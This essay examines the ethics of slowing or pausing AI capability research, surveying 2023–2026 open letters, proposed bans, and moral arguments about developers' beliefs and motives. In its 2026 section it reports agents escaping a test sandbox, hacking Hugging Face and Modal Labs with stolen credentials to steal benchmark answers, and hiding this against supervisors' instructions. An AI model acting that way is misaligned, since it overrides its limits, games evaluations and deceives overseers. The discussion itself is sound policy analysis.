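# The ethics of deliberately slowing or stopping AI capability research

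## What slowing or stopping AI capability research means

Capability research in artificial intelligence (AI) is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, through better algorithms, more computing power, or better data and training. Since 2023 a growing number of people, including many capability researchers, have argued that companies or governments should deliberately limit it. Some favour pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities improve without halting the work. Others favour a pause, or moratorium, which halts a defined kind of work for a set time or until some condition is met. A few want a permanent ban.

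The argument is mostly about frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. Training a model means running a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the training data or earn high scores. Developers increasingly run finished models as agents, giving a model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and leaving it to work through many steps by itself. Some developers openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task.

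Safety research is work meant to make AI systems do what people intend and to limit the harm they can cause. Most people who want less capability research want more safety research, so their proposals depend on telling the two apart, but in practice they overlap. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for developers to concentrate on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Safety researchers would count most of these as their own goals. Yet a more accurate system is also more capable, and so is a more robust one, because it keeps working when conditions change.

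Testing can also serve both safety and capability research. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show agents finding and exploiting flaws in real software. A developer can use results like these to recognize danger, but could also train agents to score higher on the tests.

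Safety researchers also depend on capable models as tools. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless, and that pausing for a year at the time of OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, would have changed nothing. He has since seen agents speed up the best safety researchers he knows, and now thinks six extra months might decide how things go. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, a halt in 2019 would have deprived safety researchers of tools they now rely on, and a halt today would help them more than one could have then.

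### The calls of 2023 and 2025

The institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and has since collected 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they were not calling for "a pause on AI development in general".

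The laboratories did not stop, and their models surpassed GPT-4 long ago. The letter's wording still matters because later campaigners changed the parts that had caused trouble. The letter contained no measure of a system's power, so a laboratory could have disputed whether its next model fell under the pause. The six-month limit also had no clear connection to the standard of proof, since nobody could know in advance whether six months would be enough to meet it.

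The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, sets no time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should not be lifted until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be built safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The institute has published different signature counts. Its list of open letters gives 134,015, while the statement's own page has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition on the campaigning site Ekō. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the political strategist Steve Bannon.

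Even the signatories disagree about whether this amounts to a ban. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, the institute's press release, Hardin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading holds if developers can meet the two conditions, but if they never can, the prohibition is permanent. The statement also does not specify who would impose the prohibition or who would judge whether consensus or buy-in existed. In a poll that the institute released at the launch, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but nobody has said what level of support would count as buy-in.

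The definition of superintelligence is also loose. The statement requires it to significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release requires only "most". A developer would reach the press release's threshold well before the statement's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the policy writer Dean Ball and others objected at the time that the statement gave no details on how to carry out a moratorium, which would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

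### What changed in 2026

The question moved from campaigners to the AI companies themselves partly because AI had begun to do much of the work of building AI. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Writing code is only part of research, but there were other signs. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI had used its model Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture.

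Many researchers worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors, and each generation may build the next faster than people could. Misalignment, meaning that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, would then be harder to notice and correct in time. Anthropic wrote in a post that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the same post as urging an industrywide pause. A company can want the option to pause without wanting to use it yet, but much of the public argument that summer did not clearly distinguish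 the two.

Agents also broke out of the environments in which developers were testing them. On 20 July OpenAI described how a model it had not yet released had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A day later OpenAI made a much larger disclosure, covered by Axios in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had been testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a cybersecurity benchmark. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta ...* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the models found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face detected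 and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to the tests.

The agents also entered the systems of a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part and tried to hide what they were doing, while acknowledging to one another that it went against their supervisors' instructions. Neither company suffered a catastrophe, but the episode showed that a frontier developer could lose control of its own agents during a routine evaluation and that an outsider could notice first.

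### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week later, on 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported it, as The Standard reported in *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI*. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, by Willison's count. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

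The signatories' only request was that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down, and they named no date or threshold at which anyone should. They wanted to be able to pace the automation of AI research, which is narrower than capability research as a whole. They turned to government because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

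Because the request is so modest, readers can infer little from a signature about what the signer would support next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promises to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, also signed. He did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing it. He had made a similar complaint about the 2025 statement.

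Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not open a joint statement by saying the bridge could improve commutes. Mowshowitz agrees that the opening is weak but defends the vagueness as necessary to get so many senior people to sign. He is probably right, but the vagueness also means that nobody can cite the 1,324 signatures as support for a pause.

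In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down, and other major developers backed him, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

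### Where a halt can fall

A halt can apply at any stage between a developer's first idea and the sale of a product, and a halt at an earlier stage restricts more people.

| Stage | What stops | Whom the halt binds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Study of new algorithms, designs and training methods | Anyone who does such work, including university groups and independent researchers |
| Training | Computations that would produce a more capable model | The few organisations that can pay for them, and perhaps their suppliers of chips and data centres |
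| Internal use | Running an unreleased model inside the company, for tests or for further AI research | The developer and its staff |
| Public release | Selling access to a model or publishing it for download | The developer directly, and its would-be users indirectly |

The later stages have examples from 2026. At the release stage, US export controls led to the suspension of Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. At the internal-use stage, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype that had attacked Hugging Face and cut off its own researchers' access to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had also forced the company to pause training, although Axios later reported a pause in only parts of its frontier development.

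OpenAI had never intended to release that prototype, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the breach. This is a strong reason to consider rules for earlier stages. Some campaigners want rules that start at design. The declaration on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* would forbid anyone to design systems that can replicate or improve themselves without human involvement. It would also require independent review before developers build highly autonomous systems that humans might not be able to control. A proposed treaty would ban some research outright. Such rules address the danger earlier, but they also restrict people who own no large computers and may never build anything dangerous.

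### How far a halt can go

Pacing is the mildest restraint, but it requires several developers to accept it together, because one that slows alone falls behind. In September 2026, state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California asked the frontier companies to immediately negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, with third parties to verify it. Under the plan Senator Scott Wiener's office announced, the framework would bind the companies that joined it and would not replace state, federal or international action.

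A conditional pause begins or ends when something specific happens. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the risk level that its own policy calls "critical", until the company can build better controls. The pledge binds only OpenAI, which also decides whether the condition has been met. Several outside safety experts told Fortune that the July breach may have met it; OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of that month. Mowshowitz proposes a legal duty to stop training frontier models whenever a company fails set safety and testing requirements, which would take part of the decision away from developers. As Russell reads it, the 2025 statement also proposes a conditional pause, though its conditions would bind every developer in the world.

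A fixed moratorium, like the one "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for in 2023, ends after a stated time. Everyone can see when it starts and stops, which makes it easier to accept and to check. However, the danger may still be there when it ends.

An indefinite ban has no end date. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause advanced AI development. It would also direct the US government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere. He had not yet released the full text, but he described superintelligence as an artificial mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". If the bill keeps that wording, a developer could argue that the ban doesn't cover its system because the company can control it. Regulators would then have to decide whether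 the system can be controlled, which is the question that prompted the ban.

A person may accept some of these restraints and reject others, depending on how they answer two moral questions: whether the research is wrong and, if it is, who must do what about it. Someone may think that training the next model wrongs the public and still doubt that one company must stop while its rivals continue, or that an engineer there must resign.

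## Criticising the research or criticising the reasons for it

Many of the harshest complaints about AI companies concern what the people in charge believe, how they explain themselves, or where the money goes, rather than capability research itself. A company could answer some of these complaints without changing any training runs, but it could answer others only by stopping the research.

### Four targets and a test

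Suppose a laboratory is training a model that it hopes will take over much of AI research. A critic could object to four things.

| Target | What the critic might say |
|---|---|
| The research | "They should not train this model, because nobody knows how to keep it under control." |
| The beliefs that support it | "They think they can control the model, and their own tests give them no good ground to think so." |
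| The rationalisations offered for it | "They say a rival would build it anyway, but they thought of that after they had decided to build it." |
| The decision to fund it | "Investors gave them five billion dollars for this, and almost any other branch of AI would have made better use of it." |

There are real examples of all four complaints. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible), condemns the research. It argues that joining frontier capability work without an ironclad method of alignment is among the worst mistakes a person can make.

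*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines the beliefs in two corporate essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of task. It finds that both essays present AGI as the natural next stage of human progress. One essayist begins the story with melted sand, the raw material of chips, and writes that the method "worked", when he could have written that a company bet on it. *What just happened?*, a post about the history of AI safety research, is about rationalisations. Its author complains that once researchers had to justify each project by its expected effects, they found it easy to invent reasons why whatever they were doing would help.

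In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should pursue many specific goals instead of AGI. They don't object to AI research as such. Their complaint is partly about funding, and they suggest spreading computing power more evenly among these goals.

When a laboratory's managers say that a rival would build a model anyway, they may be reporting the belief that led them to build it, or they may be rationalising. They are rationalising if they would build it regardless of what the rival did, even if what they say about the rival is true.

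Critics often mix complaints about the research with complaints about the reasons for it, sometimes within one sentence. We can separate them by imagining that the developer believes exactly what the evidence supports and gives her real reasons for going ahead, but still starts the same training run on the same day. A complaint is about the research if it still applies in this case, and about her reasons if it doesn't. For a complaint about funding, the beliefs to correct are the investors'. The objection that they fell for hype would then no longer apply, but the objection that other research needed the money more still would.

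The test needs some care, because correcting a belief can create a new complaint. If a developer wrongly thinks her model is safe, and keeps running it after being corrected, she is then knowingly running a dangerous model, which is worse but was not the original complaint.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) is harder to classify. It argues that general intelligence may in the long run be bad for a species that has it, so aligning AGI with human values would not settle whether anyone should build it. It does not call for a prohibition, but it shifts the burden of proof to the builders. This is still a criticism of building AGI itself, since even a developer with faultless beliefs would need to justify doing so. But whether building it is wrong depends on what the evidence supports at the time, not on what the developer believes.

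### The shipowner

William Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. Others have raised doubts about its safety, and the owner wonders whether he should pay for an overhaul. He talks himself out of it by reasoning that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will surely protect so many families, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. He sincerely comes to believe the ship is safe, watches it leave with a light heart, and collects the insurance when it sinks in mid-ocean.

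Clifford, an English mathematician, holds the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity does not excuse him, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. He reached it by stifling his doubts when he should have investigated them. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship was sound all along and makes this voyage and many others safely. He considers the owner exactly as guilty as before, though no one has found him out.

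According to Bivona, in *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*, Clifford first presented the paper to the Metaphysical Society, a debating club, and Matthew Arnold was among those who sharply criticised it. The Spectator complained in January 1877 that Clifford's shipowner was an unfair illustration of the wickedness of credulity. The shipowner is certainly more than credulous, since he saves the price of an overhaul and the insurers cover his loss. Readers may blame him partly for his greed. But an owner who deceived himself for no gain would still have risked the lives of passengers who could not inspect the hull.

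Clifford expected another objection, that the owner was wrong to send the ship but not wrong to believe she was sound. He agreed that even a man who cannot help being certain can choose to have the hull inspected, and has a duty to do so. But he denied that anyone can condemn the action without also condemning the belief, because a man who already believes his ship is sound, or badly wants to, will not inspect her as fairly as a man in doubt. The same bias could affect frontier developers, who do much of the testing of their own models.

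Clifford's story allows three separate verdicts, and changing its details can produce almost every combination of them. An act is objectively wrong if someone who knew all the relevant facts would have had decisive reason not to do it. It is wrong relative to the evidence if the evidence that the person had, or could easily have obtained, weighed decisively against it. A belief is culpable if the person is to blame for how he came to hold it.

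| The owner | Wrong given the facts? | Wrong given the evidence? | Culpable belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stifles well-founded doubts, and the ship sinks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stifles the same doubts, but the ship is sound and arrives | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has her properly surveyed, but a flaw that nobody could have found sinks her | Yes | No | No |
| Believes her sound and won't open the surveyor's report, which in fact clears her | No | No | Yes |
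| Knows she is rotten and sends her anyway, and she sinks | Yes | Yes | No |

The owner who won't open the report has a culpable belief but does nothing wrong by sending the ship. The owner who knows the ship is rotten believes nothing false, yet is the worst of the owners. So a culpable belief is not a reliable sign of a wrong action, or the reverse.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a historical case that shows the difference between judging an act by the facts and judging it by the evidence available at the time. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and concluded that this was very unlikely, though their report called further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not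 have ignited, so on this count the test was not objectively wrong. But the people in charge did not know this, and whether they acted wrongly on the evidence depends on how much doubt remained and how much is tolerable when everyone's life is at stake. Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI reported that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, said that further research was needed, and released it. The model did not end the world, but that does not prove OpenAI had enough evidence to release it.

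Nobody arguing about the next model knows all the facts about it, so a critic who wants to object early enough to make a difference has to rely on the evidence.

### Four developers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is a fairly close example of a developer who reasons well but does dangerous work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, he explained why he was leaving a large philanthropic funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. That is not capability research, but his new employer does a great deal of it. He wrote that the technology Anthropic and others are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thought that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits did not currently justify the risk. In his view, the only viable justification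 was that someone else might build it anyway. He still judged Anthropic good for the world on balance, though with less confidence than he would have liked.

A critic who fears extinction from AI will mostly agree with Carlsmith about the danger. If she thinks he should not have joined Anthropic, she has to object to the work itself or dispute his judgement of how Anthropic's presence affects the race. Urging him to take the risk more seriously won't help in either case.

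A developer can also deceive himself while doing harmless work. For example, the owner of a small company that makes a chatbot for booking dentists' appointments might persuade himself that it is about to become superintelligent, and ignore everyone who tells him otherwise. If he gave up this belief, he would still have a useful chatbot. His investors might have a grievance, but there would be no reason to stop him. Some people who think AI is overhyped see the frontier developers in much this way, though they usually add that the companies' existing products do harm.

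A developer can test her model carefully, invite outsiders to check her work, follow the evidence and still wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe, because the evidence was misleading. She is not to blame for that belief, and on the evidence she had, she did nothing wrong. But nobody should be running the model, and that objection still applies in full if someone corrects her belief and she keeps it running.

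It is much harder to say which actual developers are like her. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to critics who tell them that their work will destroy the world. They complain that these critics have no standard argument for them to answer. If they are right about the risk, the critics' charge fails. If they are wrong, they may be honestly mistaken or they may resemble the shipowner, depending on how they have treated the evidence against their view. How sincere they sound doesn't help us tell which, since the shipowner was sincere too.

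Finally, a developer may know the danger and not care. He has no false belief to correct, but one could extend the test to his motives by imagining that he cares deeply about the risk and still runs the same model. He would perhaps be a better person, but everyone else would be in as much danger as before.

Häggström argues that the heads of the leading companies cannot claim to be unaware of the danger. Sam Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. But people can know of a danger, care about it, and still go ahead for other reasons. Häggström suggests several, including the belief that someone else would do the work if they didn't, overconfidence about solving alignment, and commercial pressure. He adds that explaining their choice does not automatically excuse it. Judging whether particular developers deceive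 themselves requires evidence, and the answer would not change how dangerous their work is.

### The case for criticising only the reasons

Some people would leave the research alone and criticise only the thinking behind it. Few of them set out the whole argument, but put together it has three premises:

1. Inquiry is neutral. Finding out how to make AI more capable is neither right nor wrong in itself.
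2. Informed people disagree about the risk, so critics have no right to condemn other people's work on the strength of their own estimates.
3. Better reasoning would correct the conduct. If the research really is too dangerous, developers who weighed the evidence properly would stop.

It would follow that critics should work on developers' reasoning and let the research take care of itself.

People who claim that inquiry is neutral often also think that discoveries simply happen. Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", which echoes a remark by Robert Oppenheimer about science. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that even the goals of AI research contain value judgements. Anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having. When OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work,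 it puts economic value first.

This shows that the research involves values, but not that it is wrong. A simpler and stronger objection is that capability research goes beyond inquiry. Researchers also build and run systems whose actions can affect people outside the experiment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test at the time. Someone can believe that no knowledge should be off limits and still object to that experiment.

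A commenter on *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, saw a big difference between someone who builds a technology in order to kill everyone and someone who disagrees about the risk and wants to improve the world. He added that many people sincerely believe vaccines or genetically modified crops endanger their lives, and that they too may come to see scientists as evil. Another commenter replied that some accomplished scientists think AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone, while none think this about vaccines.

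The first commenter has a strong case on how to judge developers as people, which is what the exchange is about. But disagreement about the risk is a much weaker defence of the research itself. If half the people in a harbour think a ship is sound and half think it is rotten, they have a reason to inspect it before it sails. Häggström therefore puts the burden on developers to show convincingly, before they deploy a model, that the risk is small.

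But others place the burden of justification on those who want to slow AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, and calls such deaths "a form of murder". If he is right about the deaths, a pause also needs justifying. Critics can still object to the research despite this disagreement, but they must compare the dangers of going ahead with the harms of waiting.

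The premise that better reasoning would correct the conduct is the weakest of the three. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with current knowledge. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some of its competitors would continue anyway. If he is right about those competitors, a developer could reason without error and still continue its research.

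Persuasion also works unevenly. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on Scott Alexander's blog, argues that if the leading companies slowed down, because their leaders were persuaded or their employees quit, the technological lead would pass to companies that cared less about safety. The post describes an earlier stage of the race, when its author expected Facebook and Salesforce to be next in line, but the same problem would arise with other companies.

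A defender could reply that legislators and voters can reason better too, and that they could restrain the companies that don't listen. That is true, but they would do so by making a rule about research, so the argument would no longer apply only to the reasons for it.

### The case for criticising the research

The opposite argument starts from the premise that good faith does not make a dangerous act safe, since a rotten ship sinks just as fast when its owner is honest. One commenter on the LessWrong post about enmity wrote that he wants anyone who is going to kill him stopped, "whether they're evil or not".

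One objection is that this assumes the danger, which is in dispute. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position*, another forum post, goes further and suggests that people need to understand how AGI works before they can do alignment research on it. On that view, some capability research may eventually make AI safe, and a critic who condemns all of it may be prolonging the danger.

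A subtler objection is that good faith, though it cannot make a dangerous run safe, affects what the developer does next. Someone who honestly follows the evidence will notice warning signs and change course, unlike someone who stifles doubts. Over a long series of models, the quality of a developer's reasoning may therefore matter more to everyone's safety than the danger of any single run. This seems right as long as mistakes are small enough to learn from, but if one mistake could be final, an honest developer may learn of it no sooner than a dishonest one.

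The second premise is that nobody can verify motives, so critics and regulators should look at what people do. In the comments under Carlsmith's post, one reader thought he was straining to justify a job he already knew to be unconscionable, while another thought he had simply weighed the objections and replies differently. The post was unusually candid and several thousand words long, but it did not settle the matter. Introspection might not settle it either, since people who deceive themselves usually don't know they are doing it.

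Motives can be hard to observe, but people judge them all the time. Courts infer intent from letters, money and what a defendant did next, and companies leave plenty of records. More importantly, a developer's reasons can be assessed without knowing the developer's motives. Anyone can check whether "a rival would build it anyway" is true, and whether it would justify the work if it were. Research isn't always easy to observe either, since much of it happens inside companies and an outsider may not be able to tell safety work from capability work. The difficulty of judging motives is a good reason not to make the legality of research depend on the researcher's sincerity, but it doesn't justify ignoring bad arguments that developers have published.

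The case for criticising the research is stronger than the case for criticising the reasons for it, but its conclusion is conditional. If the evidence shows that a training run is too dangerous, the developer's good faith does not make it acceptable. Deciding whether the evidence shows this requires arguments about risk, consent and the downsides of delay, which insight into developers' motives cannot replace. Criticism of the reasons matters most where outsiders cannot see the evidence and have to decide whom to trust.

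### What turns on the choice

Critics who object to different things would be satisfied by different changes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask the field to set specific goals, pursue many approaches and include more communities and disciplines. A six-month pause would not meet those requests, and researchers could meet all of them while still producing ever more capable models. Meeting them would not answer the complaint in "Several promising software engineers have asked me", which warns against even most safety work inside the companies, on the ground that it enables or excuses further scaling.

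The choice also affects who is to blame. Geoffrey Miller (2025), in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize ...*, wants to condemn the people as well as the work, including executives, investors, ordinary employees and those who do safety work at the companies. He thinks people who say that AI threatens everyone's children but decline to denounce anyone cannot expect others to believe them. One respondent accepted "The work you're doing is evil" but rejected "You're evil", arguing that some people who do evil things are not evil, and that calling them evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually.

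An alignment researcher at OpenAI also replied, saying that he works there because he takes the risk from AI very seriously. Since he and Miller largely agree about the danger, Miller's complaint against him has to rest on what he does or on what his work enables.

A commenter in the 2026 discussion of enmity suggested that "mass manslaughterer" would be more accurate than "mass murderer" for someone whose AI killed everyone. The law distinguishes murder from manslaughter largely by the killer's state of mind. Criticism of the act can establish that somebody did something wrong, but to decide how much to blame them, we also need to know what they believed and how they came to believe it.

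Critics also have to decide how far blame extends. In *Then, what should those people actually do with that knowledge?*, a forum exchange about stigma, one participant would blame those responsible for building AGI or superintelligence, but not people only loosely associated with it, such as developers of self-driving cars. Within a company, a person's complicity depends on what they contribute.

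If the research is the problem, the natural remedy is a pause, ban or limit that applies to all developers, sincere or not. If the problem is beliefs and rationalisations, the remedies include outside reviewers, published arguments and conflict-of-interest rules. If the problem is the funding, the money should go elsewhere. Some proposals combine these remedies. Under the proposal in the 2023 open letter, developers would have to show that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A regulator would not need to know whether a system is safe or its developer sincere, only whether the evidence is good enough. A rule of this kind restricts the act and judges it by the evidence, which makes it more practical than a rule about motives or about facts that nobody has yet.

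Whether critics target the research or the reasons for it strongly affects their alliances, because people who think AI is overhyped and people who think it is deadly disagree about what the technology can do. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes a related quarrel between researchers who work on present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and those who work on the risk of extinction. Häggström, who belongs mostly to the second group, thinks the main source of conflict is a belief that the two compete for attention. He finds that the demands for silence come overwhelmingly from those concerned with present harms.

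Limited and inconclusive evidence suggests that work on AI safety and work on AI's present harms may help each other. One study found that work on present harms gained attention and resources after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, although other events could explain the rise. In an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling present harms.

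Criticism of beliefs tends to split such an alliance. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, who appeared together at Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, trace that race to a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that the label applies both to Andreessen, who wants AI to advance faster, and to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause research on it indefinitely. Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore want much the same policy, but Torres thinks Yudkowsky's ideas are helping to drive the research. Brennan, who defends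 the movements, thinks the underlying dispute is about facts, above all whether AI might drive us extinct within decades.

People with different concerns about AI can stay united more easily around a shared objection to the research, because they need not agree on why they object. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* supports this approach on practical grounds, arguing that protests about future superintelligence attract few people, whereas anger about lost jobs and unaccountable billionaires is widespread. It cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

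An alliance can also hide a disagreement about whether to build superintelligence. A commenter under *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* wants to split what he calls a "conflationary alliance", in which people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, share a name with people who don't. He does not think the other side is immoral for its view, but he expects the two policies to have very different results.

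People who think AI is overhyped and people who think it is deadly could both support a limit on huge training runs, the first group because the runs waste money and the second because they might kill us. The two groups would probably stop agreeing if the investment boom collapsed. Those who object to hype would have much of what they wanted, and little reason to support costly international enforcement against a machine they believe nobody can build. Those who fear extinction would still want to stop any laboratory that kept making progress.

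## Developers' beliefs, motives and funding

Häggström offers four explanations for why the heads of the leading AI companies continue work they admit is dangerous. They may believe that someone else would build superintelligence if they didn't, that humanity will be better off if their own company builds it first, or that they can solve alignment in time. They may also be doing what the market rewards. He thinks all four contribute, though none is automatically an excuse, and he warns that speculating about other people's psychology can be uncharitable.

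### Explanations and excuses

The belief that someone else will build superintelligence anyway is hard to reconcile with the belief that one's own company must build it first. If superintelligence would be the same and arrive at the same time whoever built it, no company would gain by building it first. A developer who holds both beliefs must think that their company can affect what superintelligence is like, though not when it arrives.

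That position is coherent, but the history of the companies counts against it. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later of xAI, Elon Musk's company, distrusted OpenAI. They may all have had good grounds for their distrust, but the result was four competing laboratories instead of one. The added competition very likely affected the timing of superintelligence, and at most one of the four can be the company that humanity needs to win.

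Developers' confidence that "we can handle it", which Häggström attributes to a macho company culture, explains less of their behaviour now than when he wrote in August 2025. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Some want to stop training new ones entirely. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. Executives who give this warning can't also defend themselves by saying they were sure they could handle the technology.

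The remaining motives are market pressure and competition with rivals. Häggström compares a company moved by both to a player who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The fact that everyone else defects and that she gains by defecting explains the player's choice, but to excuse it she would at least have to show that she had tried to get the others to stop and would stop if they did. The companies' requests for shared limits since September 2026 are some evidence of this, though such requests are easy to make.

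Anthropic has also made a larger sacrifice by pushing back its release schedule and delaying pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model by six weeks. Dario Amodei confirmed both delays in November. They are modest evidence that the company's fears affect its conduct, and they are also evidence about whether anyone can slow down.

### The belief that advanced AI is inevitable

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean only that it is physically possible, or that somebody will build it eventually. Neither claim is enough to decide what a government should do this year. A pause would be pointless only if advanced AI were going to arrive soon whatever companies and governments did, which is much harder to support.

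In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies how automated systems affect people, describe how speculation about AGI turns into an assumption that it will arrive. Someone first speculates that AGI will exist with some probability. Others then take its arrival as given and fit every policy around it, instead of treating it as one outcome that policy may promote or avoid. The public stops asking which AI systems it wants and asks only how to align the one that is coming. Müller and Spielkamp find this habit among both optimists and pessimists.

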